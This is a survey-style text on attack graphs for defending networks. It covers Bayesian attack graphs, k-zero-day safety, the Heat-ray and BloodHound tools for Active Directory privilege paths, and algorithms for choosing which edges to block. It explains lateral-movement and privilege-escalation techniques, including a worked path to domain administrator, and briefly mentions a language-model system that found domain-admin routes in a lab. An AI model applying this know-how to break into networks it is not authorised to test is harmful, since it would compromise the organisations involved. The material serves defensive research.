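Many researchers assign each edge a chance of success, so that a doubtful step counts for less than a reliable one. The usual way to combine these chances is a Bayesian attack graph, in which each node has a table giving its chance of compromise for every combination of compromised nodes directly before it. For the backup server B in the six-node network, the chance is 0.9 if the intruder holds only the database D, 0.7 with only the staff computer P, 1 − (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.97 with both, and 0 with neither. If a step needs several conditions, the chance is 0 unless all of them hold.

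Defenders can also use such a graph during an attack. If they discover that an intruder controls B, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the intruder also controls another node rises from 0.6 to 0.77 for P and from 0.4 to 0.6 for D. Larger graphs need efficient methods to update these probabilities. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* calculates that listing every combination of states for 40 nodes would take 8,192 gigabytes of memory, and presents methods that can handle hundreds of nodes.

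The calculation is sound, but its inputs are weak. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) still divides a flaw's severity score by ten to get its chance of success, so 8.8 becomes 0.88. Severity scores do not measure that chance, but *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* accepts them because nothing better is available. It prefers the part of the score that rates how difficult the flaw is to exploit. Even that would help only with O→W, the only step in the six-node network that relies on a software flaw.

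Small errors in these probabilities can change which path ranks higher. If the chance that staff fall for phishing is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the probability for the path through P drops from 0.378 to 0.315, which is lower than the 0.324 for the path through the web server.

The model also treats success on one machine as independent of success on another. But a tool that works on one server will probably work on the next server with the same flaw. If each step has a 0.5 chance of success, the model gives a 0.25 chance that both succeed, while the true figure could be close to 0.5. The model also leaves out phishing, insiders and unannounced flaws.

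### Counting unknown flaws

Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed a measure that avoids chances altogether. They called it k-zero-day safety, after the term "zero-day" for a flaw that is not yet publicly known. They assume that any program reachable over the network may contain such a flaw, and count how many different ones an intruder would need. The fuller account, *k-Zero Day Safety*, appeared in 2014. In simplified notation, its definition for a target *a* is:

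*k*(*a*) = min *n*(*q*), over all attack sequences *q* that end in control of *a*

Here *n*(*q*) is the number of distinct unknown flaws that the sequence *q* uses. Steps that rely on known flaws don't add to this number, and an unknown flaw counts once even if the intruder uses it on several machines. Firewalls may have unknown flaws too, so a blocked connection still counts as a possible step that uses one unknown flaw.

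In the six-node network, we assume that an unknown flaw in a machine's software gives full control of that machine, and that the machines and the firewall all have different flaws. Misconfigurations count as known steps. Since staff sometimes fall for phishing, the intruder can start from P without using an unknown flaw. The table shows *k* for the domain controller C as the company makes successive repairs.

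| Repair, in addition to those above it | *k* | Where the intruder needs unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nowhere |
| Remove the backup server's account on the domain controller (B→C) | 1 | C |
| Patch the web server (O→W) | 1 | C |
| Give the backup server its own administrator password (P→B) | 2 | B and C |
| Remove the stored password and the shared service account (W→D, D→B) | 2 | B and C |

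Removing the choke point B→C cuts every known path, but an intruder could still succeed with one unknown flaw in the domain controller. The last repair adds no protection, because the intruder can go through P. Ending all phishing would not raise *k* above 2, since a flaw in the firewall and another in C would still be enough. If B and C ran the same program with the same flaw, *k* would fall back to 1.

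In an example from Wang and colleagues, the position of a new backup server affects *k* in ways that are hard to guess. One position leaves it at 2, another lowers it to 1 by opening a new connection, and a third raises it to 3.

Computing *k* exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Ordinary shortest-path methods fail because they need each step to have a fixed weight, whereas here a step adds nothing to *k* if the intruder has already used the same flaw elsewhere. Wang and colleagues' general algorithm can take time exponential in the size of the graph. Checking whether *k* exceeds a small fixed number is much easier, and so is the exact calculation when related flaws and combined conditions mostly stay within one machine or a small group of machines. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues add in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*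 that the original method assumes a complete attack graph, which is itself hard to generate.

An incomplete graph also makes *k* misleading. If a graph of the six-node network included the web server flaw but left out all the passwords and account permissions, it would give *k* = 2, when the true value is 0.

The measure assumes that an intruder is unlikely to have several unknown flaws that all work on the same network. Suppose that each flaw is available with an independent chance of 1 in 100. A network that takes two flaws to breach (*k* = 2) then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being breached. If unknown flaws become easy to find, for example because AI agents devise new techniques, and the chance for each rises to 1 in 2, the same network, still with *k* = 2, has a 1 in 4 chance of being breached. It would take *k* = 14 to get back below 1 in 10,000. Wang and colleagues wrote that defenders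 need a larger *k* when more unknown flaws are available. The flaws might also no longer be independent, since an intruder who can find one easily can probably find the next.

### Ranking repairs with an imperfect map

Attack graph researchers can accept much of this criticism and reply that a defender mainly needs to know what to repair first. Wang and colleagues defend their own measure this way, arguing that ranking networks requires weaker assumptions than quantifying their risk. The argument holds for the choke point B→C, which stays first on the list whatever probabilities are assigned to the edges.

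There is little evidence from real or simulated attacks. NetSPA's field trials found real faults, but nobody tested the computed routes by attacking them. *From product recommendation to cyber-attack prediction* (2018) reports that five experts broadly agreed with its ranking of six predicted paths, but this compares the ranking with expert opinion rather than with attacks. The most useful support comes from a 2012 study by Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, cited by Wang and colleagues, which found that measures built on severity scores correlated with the time attackers took to compromise a system. The scores may therefore be of some use for ranking, even if they are poor estimates of probability.

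In the Swedish test, by contrast, even the simplest ranking, which puts possible attacks ahead of impossible ones, was backwards. Securing all 80 machines on MulVAL's list would not have affected 34 of the 40 successful attacks. Sommestad and Sandström suggested that ranking the paths might make the output more accurate, but they did not test this, and advised correcting the privilege levels first.

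False paths and rough numbers harm a ranking much less than missing paths do. If the service account on the database server also had full rights on the domain controller but the graph lacked that edge, B→C would still rank first even though an intruder could go around it.

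## Privilege paths in Active Directory: Heat-ray and BloodHound, from 2009

Many of the edges missing from the early graphs were permissions. MulVAL and NetSPA started from scanners' lists of software flaws, and patching a flaw removed its edge. Patching does not remove a permission that works as configured. If a service account has administrator rights on a backup server, the server will carry out that account's commands no matter who is using the account.

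The owner of such a permission may have intended it, so it may not be a misconfiguration. SpecterOps' *2025 State of Attack Path Management* (2025), a report by the company that develops BloodHound, gives the example of one person who holds two roles. Each role has only the rights it needs, so an audit that checks rights one at a time would pass both, but together they open a path that nobody approved.

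### The identity snowball attack

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, coined the term "identity snowball attack" for an intrusion that grows through other people's logins. They explained it with Kerberos, the login system that Active Directory uses:

1. Alice proves who she is once, with a password or a smartcard. Her computer then receives a ticket that lets it act on her behalf.
2. An intruder who controls her computer can use the ticket, and so can act as Alice on every machine where she has administrator rights.
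3. On each of those machines, the intruder finds the tickets of whoever has logged in there, and repeats the process.

Kerberos works as designed throughout the attack. A smartcard doesn't prevent this, because the computer receives the ticket after the smartcard check. The first internet worm had already reused identities from captured machines, and a partly automated attack in 2004 spread between several institutions in a similar way. But Dunagan and colleagues knew of no such attack inside a large company, and no earlier attempt to measure how far one could spread.

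### Heat-ray's map of one organisation

They measured it in a single organisation, which they do not name, with data from eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups. (A group is a set of accounts that receive permissions together.) It had four kinds of edge:

| Edge | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Machine → account | The account logged in to the machine | 130,796 |
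| Account → group | The account belongs to the group | 3,695,878 |
| Account → machine | The account has administrator rights on the machine | 309,182 |
| Group → machine | Everyone in the group has administrator rights on the machine | 380,320 |

Dunagan and colleagues picked 1,000 machines at random from those that someone had logged in to and treated each in turn as the intruder's foothold. From 981 of them, the intruder could reach more than 1,000 other machines.

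This count assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so a patient intruder eventually catches every login in the data. A second calculation, with 100 starting machines, assumes that tickets disappear immediately after a login and that no login recurs. From the median starting point, the intruder still reached over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days. Most accounts in the organisation had administrator rights on only a few machines, but a small number had them on very many.

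The Heat-ray program looks for edges whose removal would do most to break up the graph. It tries to minimise this ratio:

cost of the removed edges ÷ number of machine pairs that their removal separates

A pair of machines is separated if an intruder on the first can no longer reach the second. Removing one edge that separates 1,000 pairs is better than removing ten that together separate 5,000, if all the edges are equally hard to remove, because it separates more pairs per edge. Choosing edges this way is known as the sparsest cut problem. Solving it exactly is NP-hard, so Heat-ray approximates the answer from a sample of shortest paths, which takes just under a minute.

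The cost of an edge reflects how much removing it would interfere with people's work. Nobody could enter costs by hand for 4.5 million edges, so Heat-ray starts with equal costs and proposes 900 changes. The administrator accepts some and rejects others, and the program uses those decisions to estimate new costs before it proposes the next 900.

At the start, 981 of 1,000 sampled machines could each serve as the starting point for an attack on more than 1,000 others. The first round of 78 changes cut that number to 453, and after ten rounds it was 41, a reduction of 96%. In the first round, nine changes removed administrator rights from large groups, some with thousands of accounts, and the other 69 changed how automated scripts log in. Later changes mostly stopped holders of powerful accounts from logging in to computers other than their own.

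Dunagan and colleagues also tried ranking groups and accounts by how many machines they connected, with the same number of proposals for each ranking. This simpler method was less effective than Heat-ray. Even with both rankings combined, over 240 of the 1,000 machines could still start a large attack.

Dunagan and colleagues calculated the figures for the improved network by deleting the edges from the graph. They judged 9,000 proposals by guidelines they had drawn up after working with the organisation's administrators, and accepted 1,745. The review took less than three hours, but making the changes would take longer, and some might interfere with work in ways the guidelines didn't anticipate. The measure also counts all machines equally, but if an intruder can reach only 50, one of those may still be a domain controller.

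### Lists and graphs

John Lambert cited Heat-ray in an April 2015 essay for Microsoft. The essay's title became a slogan in the security industry: defenders think in lists, attackers think in graphs, and attackers win as long as this is true. By lists, Lambert meant inventories that rank machines by their importance to the business but leave out the connections between them.

Lambert's example starts from a terminal server, a machine on which hundreds of employees run programs remotely. An intruder who controls it can collect their credentials over time. Two of these employees each administer a different workstation, and each workstation exposes the credentials of someone who administers the company's most valuable server. Lambert argued that everything on a path to that server needs as much protection as the server itself, including these two workstations, which would be near the bottom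 of a ranked list of assets.

The slogan describes a habit that defenders can change. Heat-ray, NetSPA and MulVAL were programs for defenders. In 2015, though, few companies used such programs to examine their permissions, while professional testers were already searching the same connections by hand.

### What BloodHound collects

In *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1* (2026), a SpecterOps podcast episode, Will Schroeder, one of these testers, recalls that he and his colleagues spent days or weeks joining logins and administrator rights into paths of eight or ten steps. This was partly because Windows security had improved. Testers who found one machine's administrator password could once use it on almost every other machine, as in the edge P→B of the six-node network. Microsoft then released a tool that gives each machine its own password. Andy Robbins, another tester, remembers thinking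 that penetration testing was over, but the testers turned to permissions instead.

Robbins, Schroeder and Rohan Vazarkar released BloodHound as a free tool in August 2016. They explained the principle in their launch talk, *Six Degrees of Domain Admin* (2016), with a simple example. If Bob is an administrator of Steve's computer and Steve is an administrator of Mary's, then Bob is in effect an administrator of Mary's too. In Neo4j's *BloodHound*, Robbins credits an earlier project by ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, which had already mapped such relationships in Active Directory.

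The first version of BloodHound had three types of node (accounts, groups and computers) and three types of edge (membership, administrator rights and sessions). Heat-ray had the same types, except that it counted the administrator rights of accounts and groups separately. A session edge runs from a computer to an account that has logged in to it, because whoever controls the computer can act as that account.

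The next large expansion added permissions over accounts and groups, such as the right to reset someone's password or to add members to a group. Schroeder estimates that this made the graph five to ten times as complex, and Robbins estimates that the expansion took at least a year.

By default, any ordinary account can read most of this data after logging in, because employees and programs need to look up accounts, groups and machines to share files or check who may open them. Schroeder gives this as a reason for starting with Active Directory. On a Linux machine, by contrast, an ordinary user cannot remotely read the file that lists who has administrator rights.

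BloodHound has to query each computer for its sessions and its own list of administrators. Windows used to give this information to any account in the domain, but Microsoft has since restricted it, starting with version 1607 of Windows 10 according to the podcast. An intruder with an ordinary account can still read the groups and the permissions, but may miss many of the session edges. A defender can run the same collection from an administrator's account and get a more complete graph.

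### A path made of ordinary permissions

Suppose an intruder has the password of Ana, who works in a company's accounts department. The shortest path from her account to the domain administrators has five edges:

| Edge | Type | Ordinary reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana → Testers | Membership | Ana tries out new versions of the reporting software |
| Testers → R | Administrator rights | The testers install each new version on the server R themselves |
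| R → Ben | Session | Ben, from IT support, has logged in to R to fix a fault |
| Ben → Server Team | Right to add members | Ben adds new colleagues to their teams' groups |
| Server Team → Domain Administrators | Membership | The server team maintains the domain controllers |

Although nobody gave Ana authority over the domain, the intruder can control R through her account, act as Ben from there, and use Ben's right to add her account to the server team. A vulnerability scan would report nothing, because no step uses a software flaw. Someone could justify each row to an auditor, although the last row gives the server team more power than most of its daily work requires.

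The 2016 version of BloodHound would not have found this path. Its graph had no edge for the right to add members, so the search would have stopped at Ben. An intruder who checked Ben's rights by hand could still have found the permission.

The user names a start, here Ana, and a target, here the Domain Administrators group. In the first round, the program finds every node one edge away from Ana. In each later round, it finds every node one edge away from those found in the previous round, skips any it already has, and records which node led to each new one. When it reaches the Domain Administrators group in the fifth round, it follows these records back to Ana to get the path. No shorter path can exist, because the program would have found it in an earlier round.

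The search examines each edge at most once, so in Heat-ray's graph it would examine no more than 4.5 million edges, however many paths they formed. Robbins's first prototype used a published program for Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, but it needed gigabytes of memory for a network of a thousand machines. BloodHound instead stored the data in Neo4j, a graph database.

The shortest path is the one with the fewest edges, or hops. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) gives the rationale that fewer hops mean fewer chances to fail or be noticed. Counting hops makes more sense for permissions than for software flaws, because a permission nearly always works when someone uses it. But hops still differ in risk. A plain hop count would choose three steps that each succeed 80% of the time over five that each succeed 95%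 of the time, even though the total chance of success is 51% for the three-step path and 77% for the five-step path.

The shortest path is also only one of many. Intelligent CIO's *A practical approach to cyber resiliency* (2023), a vendor's white paper, notes that the free version of BloodHound typically shows only the shortest paths, while most networks have hundreds or thousands. That is enough for an intruder, who needs one. A defender who closes it may find that another has taken its place. (Algorithms that choose which edges to block take this into account.)

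BloodHound's developers say that it saved them a great deal of time. Robbins remembers being on the fourteenth day of a search by hand, and he wrote in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack* that BloodHound discovers in seconds what used to take days or weeks. Vazarkar gives a more modest account in the podcast, where he says he collected the data in about two hours and then knew exactly which four machines he needed. The "seconds" cover only the query, and all these figures are the developers' own recollections. Even a two-hour search would be much faster than the old method, and this is plausible because the slow part of that method was joining the data by hand.

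*The Industrial Revolution Of Lateral Movement* (Beery, 2017) lists several tools that carry out lateral movement automatically, all of which appeared within a year after BloodHound's release.

### How many accounts have a path

Independent figures from real networks are scarce, partly because a company's graph could help someone attack it. Dunagan and colleagues analysed only one organisation in detail for this reason, and *Optimizing Cyber Response Time on Temporal Active Directory Networks Using Decoys* (2024) used artificial graphs.

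The most direct figure comes from a vendor, SpecterOps (2025), which states in a datasheet for the commercial version of BloodHound that on average more than 70% of the users in a domain have at least one path to Tier Zero, the set of accounts and machines, including the domain administrators, that control everything else. Ngo's doctoral thesis, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), repeats the figure but cites SpecterOps's chief technology officer, Jared Atkinson, so it is not independent confirmation. Quest, which markets BloodHound Enterprise alongside its own products, puts most companies' initial "risk exposure" at between 70% and 100%. Both companies benefit from a high number, and organisations that consider buying such a product may not be typical.

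An average can also hide large differences between networks. SpecterOps describes companies where the group of all domain users had administrator rights on every workstation, sometimes for years, and nobody noticed because the employees never used these rights. A single edge from that group gives every account in the domain the same onward paths. The share in a given network may therefore be close to either 0 or 100%, and an average of 70% could mean that it is near 100% in seven networks out of ten and near 0 in the other three.

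Other evidence also indicates that paths are common, but the measures differ. Heat-ray's 98% is the share of machines in one organisation in 2007 from which an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others. Ngo also cites a 2020 survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, which counted networks rather than accounts and found that penetration testers gained full control in up to 82% of them.

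Artificial graphs can look very different. *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program* (2022) used one in which only 105 of 1,493 nodes, or 7%, could reach a domain administrator. This number reflects the program that generated the graph, so it is not evidence about real companies. But defences that work well on such graphs might not work as well on a network where most accounts have a path.

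Companies can reduce the number to zero, at least for the edges that BloodHound represents. SpecterOps reports that its commercial customers often cut their exposure by over 30% in the first 30 days, and that one had no paths to Tier Zero after six months. The podcast describes another company that had run the free version on its own network for years. When Robbins and Vazarkar tested that network, BloodHound found no path from ordinary users to domain administrators, and Robbins at first suspected a bug. Keeping the number at zero takes continuing work. Ngo attributes new paths to administrators' configuration errors and to logins that break the rules, such as using a powerful account to log in to an ordinary computer.

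### Beyond Active Directory, and language models

Paths can also lead out of Active Directory into other systems. In July 2024 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in VMware's ESXi, software that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine. ESXi gave full control to any Active Directory group with a particular name, whoever had created the group. SpecterOps found real networks in which very broad groups of users had a path to that group. Since companies often run domain controllers as virtual servers, an attacker who followed such a path out of the directory could use ESXi to take control of the directory itself.

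BloodHound's developers had by then added Microsoft's cloud directory, now called Entra ID, and the paths between it and Active Directory. In July 2025 SpecterOps (2025) released version 8.0 with OpenGraph, which lets users add their own types of node and edge for other systems. SpecterOps (2026) announced extensions to the commercial version in March 2026 for the login service Okta, the code-hosting site GitHub and Mac computers. The search does not have to change for a new system, because it only follows edges. The hard part is working out which of the system's permissions give control over something else.

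SpecterOps noted in its 2025 report that users have also begun to connect BloodHound to language models. A model can turn a question in plain English into a database query, and the database can then search millions of edges without error.

A model can also look for paths by trying attacks. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes a language-model system that found two separate routes to domain administrator in a practice lab, and a continuation into a second Active Directory network. The paper calls this coverage exhaustive, but trial and error does not guarantee full coverage the way a graph search does for the edges in its data. It can, however, find steps that no graph contains.

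### What the graph leaves out

BloodHound's blind spots are almost the reverse of NetSPA's. In the six-node network, NetSPA would have stopped at the web server. BloodHound could find the shared service account (D→B) and, if the backup server's account had logged in there, the route to the domain controller (B→C). It could not find any edge that depends on phishing or on a stored or reused password. A graph combining both tools' results would still have a gap between W and D, and would contain no complete path from the outside world to the domain controller.

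Session edges go out of date. Ben's login on R may last ten minutes, but a graph from that morning will still contain it in the evening. By then the path will fail at the third step unless the intruder waits for Ben to log in again. Heat-ray's second calculation suggests that waiting is often unnecessary in a large network, since the attack spread quickly even when every ticket disappeared at once. In a small network with few powerful accounts, one expired session could matter much more.

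BloodHound also simplified the permissions. Active Directory can explicitly deny a right as well as grant it, and the first version with detailed permissions ignored denials, which can produce false paths. Robbins and Vazarkar had rarely seen denials in the networks they tested. Firewalls complicate matters further, because the right to administer a machine is of little direct use if the attacker cannot connect to it. But permissions can provide a way around the firewall too. Robbins recalls a company whose most important machines were in a separate zone that the testers could not reach directly. As he remembers it, they used Active Directory to deliver instructions to those machines, since every machine in a domain has to communicate with a domain controller.

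The graph also does not show which steps would set off an alarm, so a five-hop path that security staff watch closely looks the same as one that nobody watches. Intruders also risk being detected when they collect the data. Vazarkar calls BloodHound possibly one of the easiest tools to detect, although in its first years hardly anyone was looking for it. In the few early cases where defenders noticed it, their alarms were meant for worms and went off because one machine had contacted many others in a short time.

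Finally, a result of "no path" rules out only paths made up of the edge types in the graph. Some companies had run Active Directory's certificate service, which issues digital credentials, for 10 to 20 years before BloodHound could represent the paths through it. Schroeder recalls that when the developers added new edge types, the testers sometimes went back to well-defended networks with an early copy and found paths again, even though those networks had not become less secure.

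## Choosing which edges to cut, and proving that no path is left

A defender can use an attack graph to choose repairs. Edge blocking means removing or guarding chosen edges. The value of a block depends on which routes it leaves open and whether the intruder can try more than one. The table shows the intruder's chance of reaching the domain controller C in the six-node network after the company blocks one edge. The last column assumes that nobody notices a failed attempt and that failures are independent.

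| Blocked edge | Intruder takes the best single route | Intruder may try both routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.378 | 0.57 |
| O→W, W→D or D→B | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| O→P or P→B | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| B→C | 0 | 0 |

Blocking P→B, the shared administrator password, barely affects an intruder who picks one route, because the path through the web server is almost as good. It does more against an intruder who can try both routes, because it removes the second attempt. The contrast is sharper for D→B, where blocking does nothing against an intruder who would have gone through the staff computer, but lowers the chance of success from 0.57 to 0.378 for an intruder who could have fallen back on the web server. A defender who judges repairs only by the best remaining path would see no value in blocking D→B.

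Blocking B→C closes every route, but the backup server needs its account on the domain controller to copy and restore the controller. Deleting the account would stop those backups, so a company may have to keep B→C and find other edges to cut.

### Minimum cuts and hitting sets

A minimum cut is a cut with as few edges as possible. Its size equals the largest number of paths that have no edge in common. It can't be smaller, because each of those paths needs its own block, and a classic theorem shows that it never has to be larger. In the six-node network, B→C is a cut by itself, so one block is enough. If B→C has to stay, the company needs two blocks, because the two routes to the backup server have no edge in common. It can block any one of three edges on the web server's side and either of two on the staff computer's side, which gives six pairs. If some edges are harder to remove than others,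 the defender can give each edge a weight that reflects the difficulty and look for the cut with the lowest total weight. Standard algorithms solve both problems quickly, even for large graphs.

The problem gets harder when one repair removes several edges. Enforcing the tiers that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, for example, would remove both P→B and D→B, so a single policy would do the work of two blocks. To find the smallest number of repairs, the defender can list the ones that would break each path. If B→C has to stay and nobody can rule out phishing, the lists are:

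- **Path through the web server:** patch the web server, remove the stored password, give the database and the backups separate accounts, or enforce the tiers
- **Path through the staff computer:** give the backup server its own administrator password, or enforce the tiers

The task is to pick as few repairs as possible while including at least one from every list. This is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. Enforcing the tiers is on both lists, so that repair alone is enough. With thousands of lists, the answer is rarely so easy to see. A common approximation is to pick the repair that breaks the most paths, then the one that breaks the most of the remaining paths, and so on.

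Sheyner and Wing reduced the choice of countermeasures to this problem and solved it with textbook approximation algorithms. They tested this on a larger version of their network, in which an intruder could also take over a remote employee's computer, capture the employee's login and use it to get inside. The attack graph had 362 states. Removing one of the two ways to capture the login left 213, and then removing one way of gaining higher privileges left 66. The approximation algorithm found a single step whose removal left no attack. This step was a scan of the target through a misconfigured web proxy, a program that fetches web pages for other machines. A new version of the proxy would prevent the scan.

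The result depends on what the intruder knows. In the model, the intruder can attack the target's chat program only after a scan reveals that it is there. An intruder who already knew the layout could skip the scan, so the repair would remove a source of information but leave the route open.

### An attacker who sees the blocks

Sometimes a complete cut is too expensive, or would remove too many edges that the business needs. Researchers at the University of Adelaide treat the choice of which edges to block as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first by blocking at most *b* edges, and the attacker sees the result and takes the best route left. The model assumes that the attacker knows the network's layout. In *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) justify this assumption by pointing out that an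 intruder can scan the directory with SharpHound, the program that collects BloodHound's data.

In their version the attacker starts from a random account, such as that of whoever fell for a phishing email, and takes the path with the fewest steps. The defender's problem is:

minimise [*f*(*d*₁) + *f*(*d*₂) + … + *f*(*d*ₛ)] / *s*, over all choices of at most *b* blockable edges

Here *s* is the number of possible starting accounts, *d*₁ is the length of the shortest path still open from the first account, and *f*(*d*) is the chance of completing a path of length *d*. Guo and colleagues use *f*(*d*) = 0.95^*d*, so each step fails 5% of the time. If no path is left, *f* is 0.

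A greedy method repeatedly blocks the edge that most reduces the attacker's chance of success, until the budget runs out. It fails when one edge can replace another. In an example from Guo and colleagues, three accounts all lead to the same node, from which two equally short routes lead to the domain administrator. The defender can block two edges, but not the final steps. Blocking only one of the two routes achieves nothing, so the greedy method cuts off two of the accounts and leaves the third with a path, although blocking both routes would have stopped all three.

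Choosing which edges to block is harder than finding a minimum cut, which breaks every path. A defender with too few blocks to do that must decide which paths to leave open, and the value of each block depends on the others. Bar-Noy, Khuller and Schieber showed in 1995 that the problem is NP-hard even with a single starting point. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten edges from a thousand.

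### How the shape of Active Directory graphs helps

NP-hardness concerns the worst-case graphs, and Active Directory graphs are usually much simpler. Guo and colleagues observe that attack paths in these graphs tend to be short, since only a few steps separate an intern's account from the chief executive's. The graphs also resemble trees, because it is good practice to arrange the directory like the organisation chart. The extra edges come from exceptions, such as a computer in human resources that needs data from marketing.

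Short paths reduce the number of edge combinations worth trying. Suppose there is one starting account, no path has more than six steps, and the defender can block three edges. The defender must block an edge on the shortest path, or the attacker will use that path, so there are at most six choices worth considering for the first block. The same reasoning applies to the shortest remaining path after each block. That leaves at most 6³ = 216 combinations, compared with 166 million ways to choose three edges from a thousand. With more starting accounts, the defender can also leave some of them unprotected, which increases the number of combinations. Guo and colleagues proved that the problem stays hard in general even if the paths are short and the defender can block only a few edges.

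The resemblance to a tree helps more. Most nodes have at most one outgoing edge that is useful to an attacker, because an edge that raises privileges is usually an exception or a mistake. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* introduces the term "non-splitting path" for a chain of such nodes. An attacker on the chain can only follow it to its end, so blocking one edge is enough. The best edge to block is the last blockable one, since other chains may join before that point.

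In the six-node network only O offers a choice, so the software can replace the whole network with two edges from O to C, with chances of 0.324 and 0.378. If B→C has to stay, the only blocks worth considering are D→B and P→B. Let *x* be 1 if the company blocks P→B and 0 if not, and let *y* do the same for D→B. With a budget of one block, the problem is to make *r*, the attacker's chance on the best remaining route, as small as possible under three conditions:

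- *r* ≥ 0.378 × (1 − *x*)
- *r* ≥ 0.324 × (1 − *y*)
- *x* + *y* ≤ 1

The answer is *x* = 1, *y* = 0 and *r* = 0.324, as in the table above. Problems of this form are called integer programs, and commercial software can often solve very large ones.

The Adelaide researchers tested their methods on artificial graphs made with a generator from BloodHound's developers. The table gives the attacker's chance of success, averaged over ten trials.

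| Graph | Test | Blocks | Greedy method | Best possible blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,997 nodes, 18,795 edges | 2021 | 10 | 0.483 | 0.308 |
| 5,997 nodes, 18,795 edges | 2022 | 5 | 0.521 | 0.480 |
| 5,997 nodes, 18,795 edges | 2022 | 10 | 0.499 | 0.263 |
| 12,001 nodes, 45,780 edges | 2022 | 5 | 0.376 | 0.373 |
| 12,001 nodes, 45,780 edges | 2022 | 10 | 0.376 | 0.117 |

The 2021 and 2022 rows are not comparable with each other. In 2021 the attacker started from one of five accounts, chosen at random. In 2022 the attacker could choose the best of 20 accounts far from the target, and edges differed in how often they failed.

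On the largest graph, the greedy method did no better with ten blocks than with five, probably because the attacker always had an equally good alternative to any single edge the method considered blocking. The best choice of ten blocks cut the attacker's chance of success by more than two-thirds compared with the best five, and a desktop computer found it in 0.03 seconds. The 2022 paper suggests allowing an hour of an administrator's time for each block, so ten would take little more than a working day. But when Guo and colleagues deleted four nodes from the smaller graph to remove its loops, the greedy method found the best blocks in all ten trials.

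Neither paper gives the attacker's chance of success with no edges blocked, so the figures compare ways of choosing which edges to block but don't show how much blocking helps. The graphs may also be unusually easy, since only about 6% of the nodes in the smaller one could reach a domain administrator, far below SpecterOps's figure for real companies. The methods are fast because the graphs rarely branch, and they could take much longer on a real network that branches more often.

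The 2022 paper also lets the defender choose blocks at random. If *x* and *y* can be probabilities, the company does best to block P→B about 54% of the time and D→B the other 46%. An attacker who knows these probabilities but not the current choice has a 0.17 chance on either route, about half of 0.324. On the 12,001-node graph with ten blocks, random choice reduced the attacker's chance from 0.117 to 0.023, but it made no real difference on the smaller graph.

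The gain disappears if the attacker can see which edge the company is currently blocking. In the six-node network, such an attacker would always take the open route and succeed about 35% of the time, which is worse for the company than always blocking P→B. Random blocking therefore makes more sense for hidden monitoring than for Active Directory permissions, which intruders can usually read.

### An attacker who can try again

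So far the attacker has committed to one route. *Defending Active Directory by Combining Neural Network based Dynamic Program* drops this assumption. Each attempted step can succeed, fail or lead to detection. After a failure, the attacker keeps every node already gained and can try another edge from any of them, but detection ends the attack.

The order of attempts matters when defenders may notice them. Suppose defenders have a one-in-five chance of noticing each step in the six-node network. An intruder who tries the staff computer first, then the web server if the first attempt fails unnoticed, has about a 0.25 chance of reaching C. In the opposite order, the chance is about 0.23. Without detection, it is 0.57 in either order. With detection, blocking P→B reduces the chance to about 0.13.

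To find the best order in general, software has to track whether the attacker has passed, failed at or not yet tried each edge. With *m* edges there are up to 3^*m* combinations, or 729 for the six-node network. Collapsing the network into two non-splitting paths reduces the number to nine, but large graphs still have far too many combinations. The paper proves that even calculating the attacker's chance of success is #P-hard, or at least as hard as a large class of counting problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The defender's problem is also #P-hard with a budget of one block.

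The researchers therefore trained a neural network to estimate the attacker's chance of success against any set of blocks. An evolutionary algorithm used these estimates to search for better sets, repeatedly altering and recombining a varied collection of candidates. The researchers then trained the network further on the sets the algorithm found.

With five blocks, the attacker still succeeded about 86% of the time on a graph of 1,493 nodes. That graph was small enough for an exact calculation, which showed that no other five blocks would have done noticeably better. On graphs of 2,996 and 5,997 nodes, the attacker succeeded about 42% and 34% of the time, compared with 52% and 40% against blocks chosen by the greedy method. The figures for the larger graphs may be too low, because they measure the trained attacker's success and a better planner might succeed more often. Goel later trained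 the attacker against many sets of blocks at once, which scaled better and produced stronger defences (*Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization*, 2023).

### Which removals administrators accept

All of these models require a list of the edges that the defender may block, and that list can affect the result as much as choosing well from it. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests with 20 blocks, the attacker's lowest success rate under any of their methods was 0.438 when about 20% of edges were blockable and 0.226 when 40% were.

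There is little direct evidence of what administrators will agree to remove. The closest is from the Heat-ray study, in which the researchers accepted about one in five proposals, using guidelines based on work with an organisation's administrators.

Ngo designed a program that works around refusals. It shows the administrator a complete attack path and asks which edge to remove, then repeats this with another path until none is left or it reaches a limit. The aim is to ask as few questions as possible. The chance that the administrator picks edge *e* from path *p* is:

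Pr(*e* | *p*) = conf(*e*) / (sum of conf over all edges in *p*)

Here conf(*e*) is a score for how safe the edge is to remove. Suppose all six edges in the example have the same score and the program starts with the three-step path through the staff computer. One time in three, the administrator picks B→C and no path is left. Otherwise the program has to show the other path too, so it needs 1.67 questions on average. Starting with the four-step path would take an average of 1.75.

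Ngo tested the program on artificial graphs and on a real organisation's graph with 125,444 nodes and 1,195,432 edges. The minimum cut in the real graph was eight edges, but the program needed about 17 to 19 questions, depending on the method and on whether the limit was 20 or 30. It needed the extra questions because the administrator chose which edges to cut, and people may pick edges that close one path and leave others open. The paths had about three edges each, so they were easy to review.

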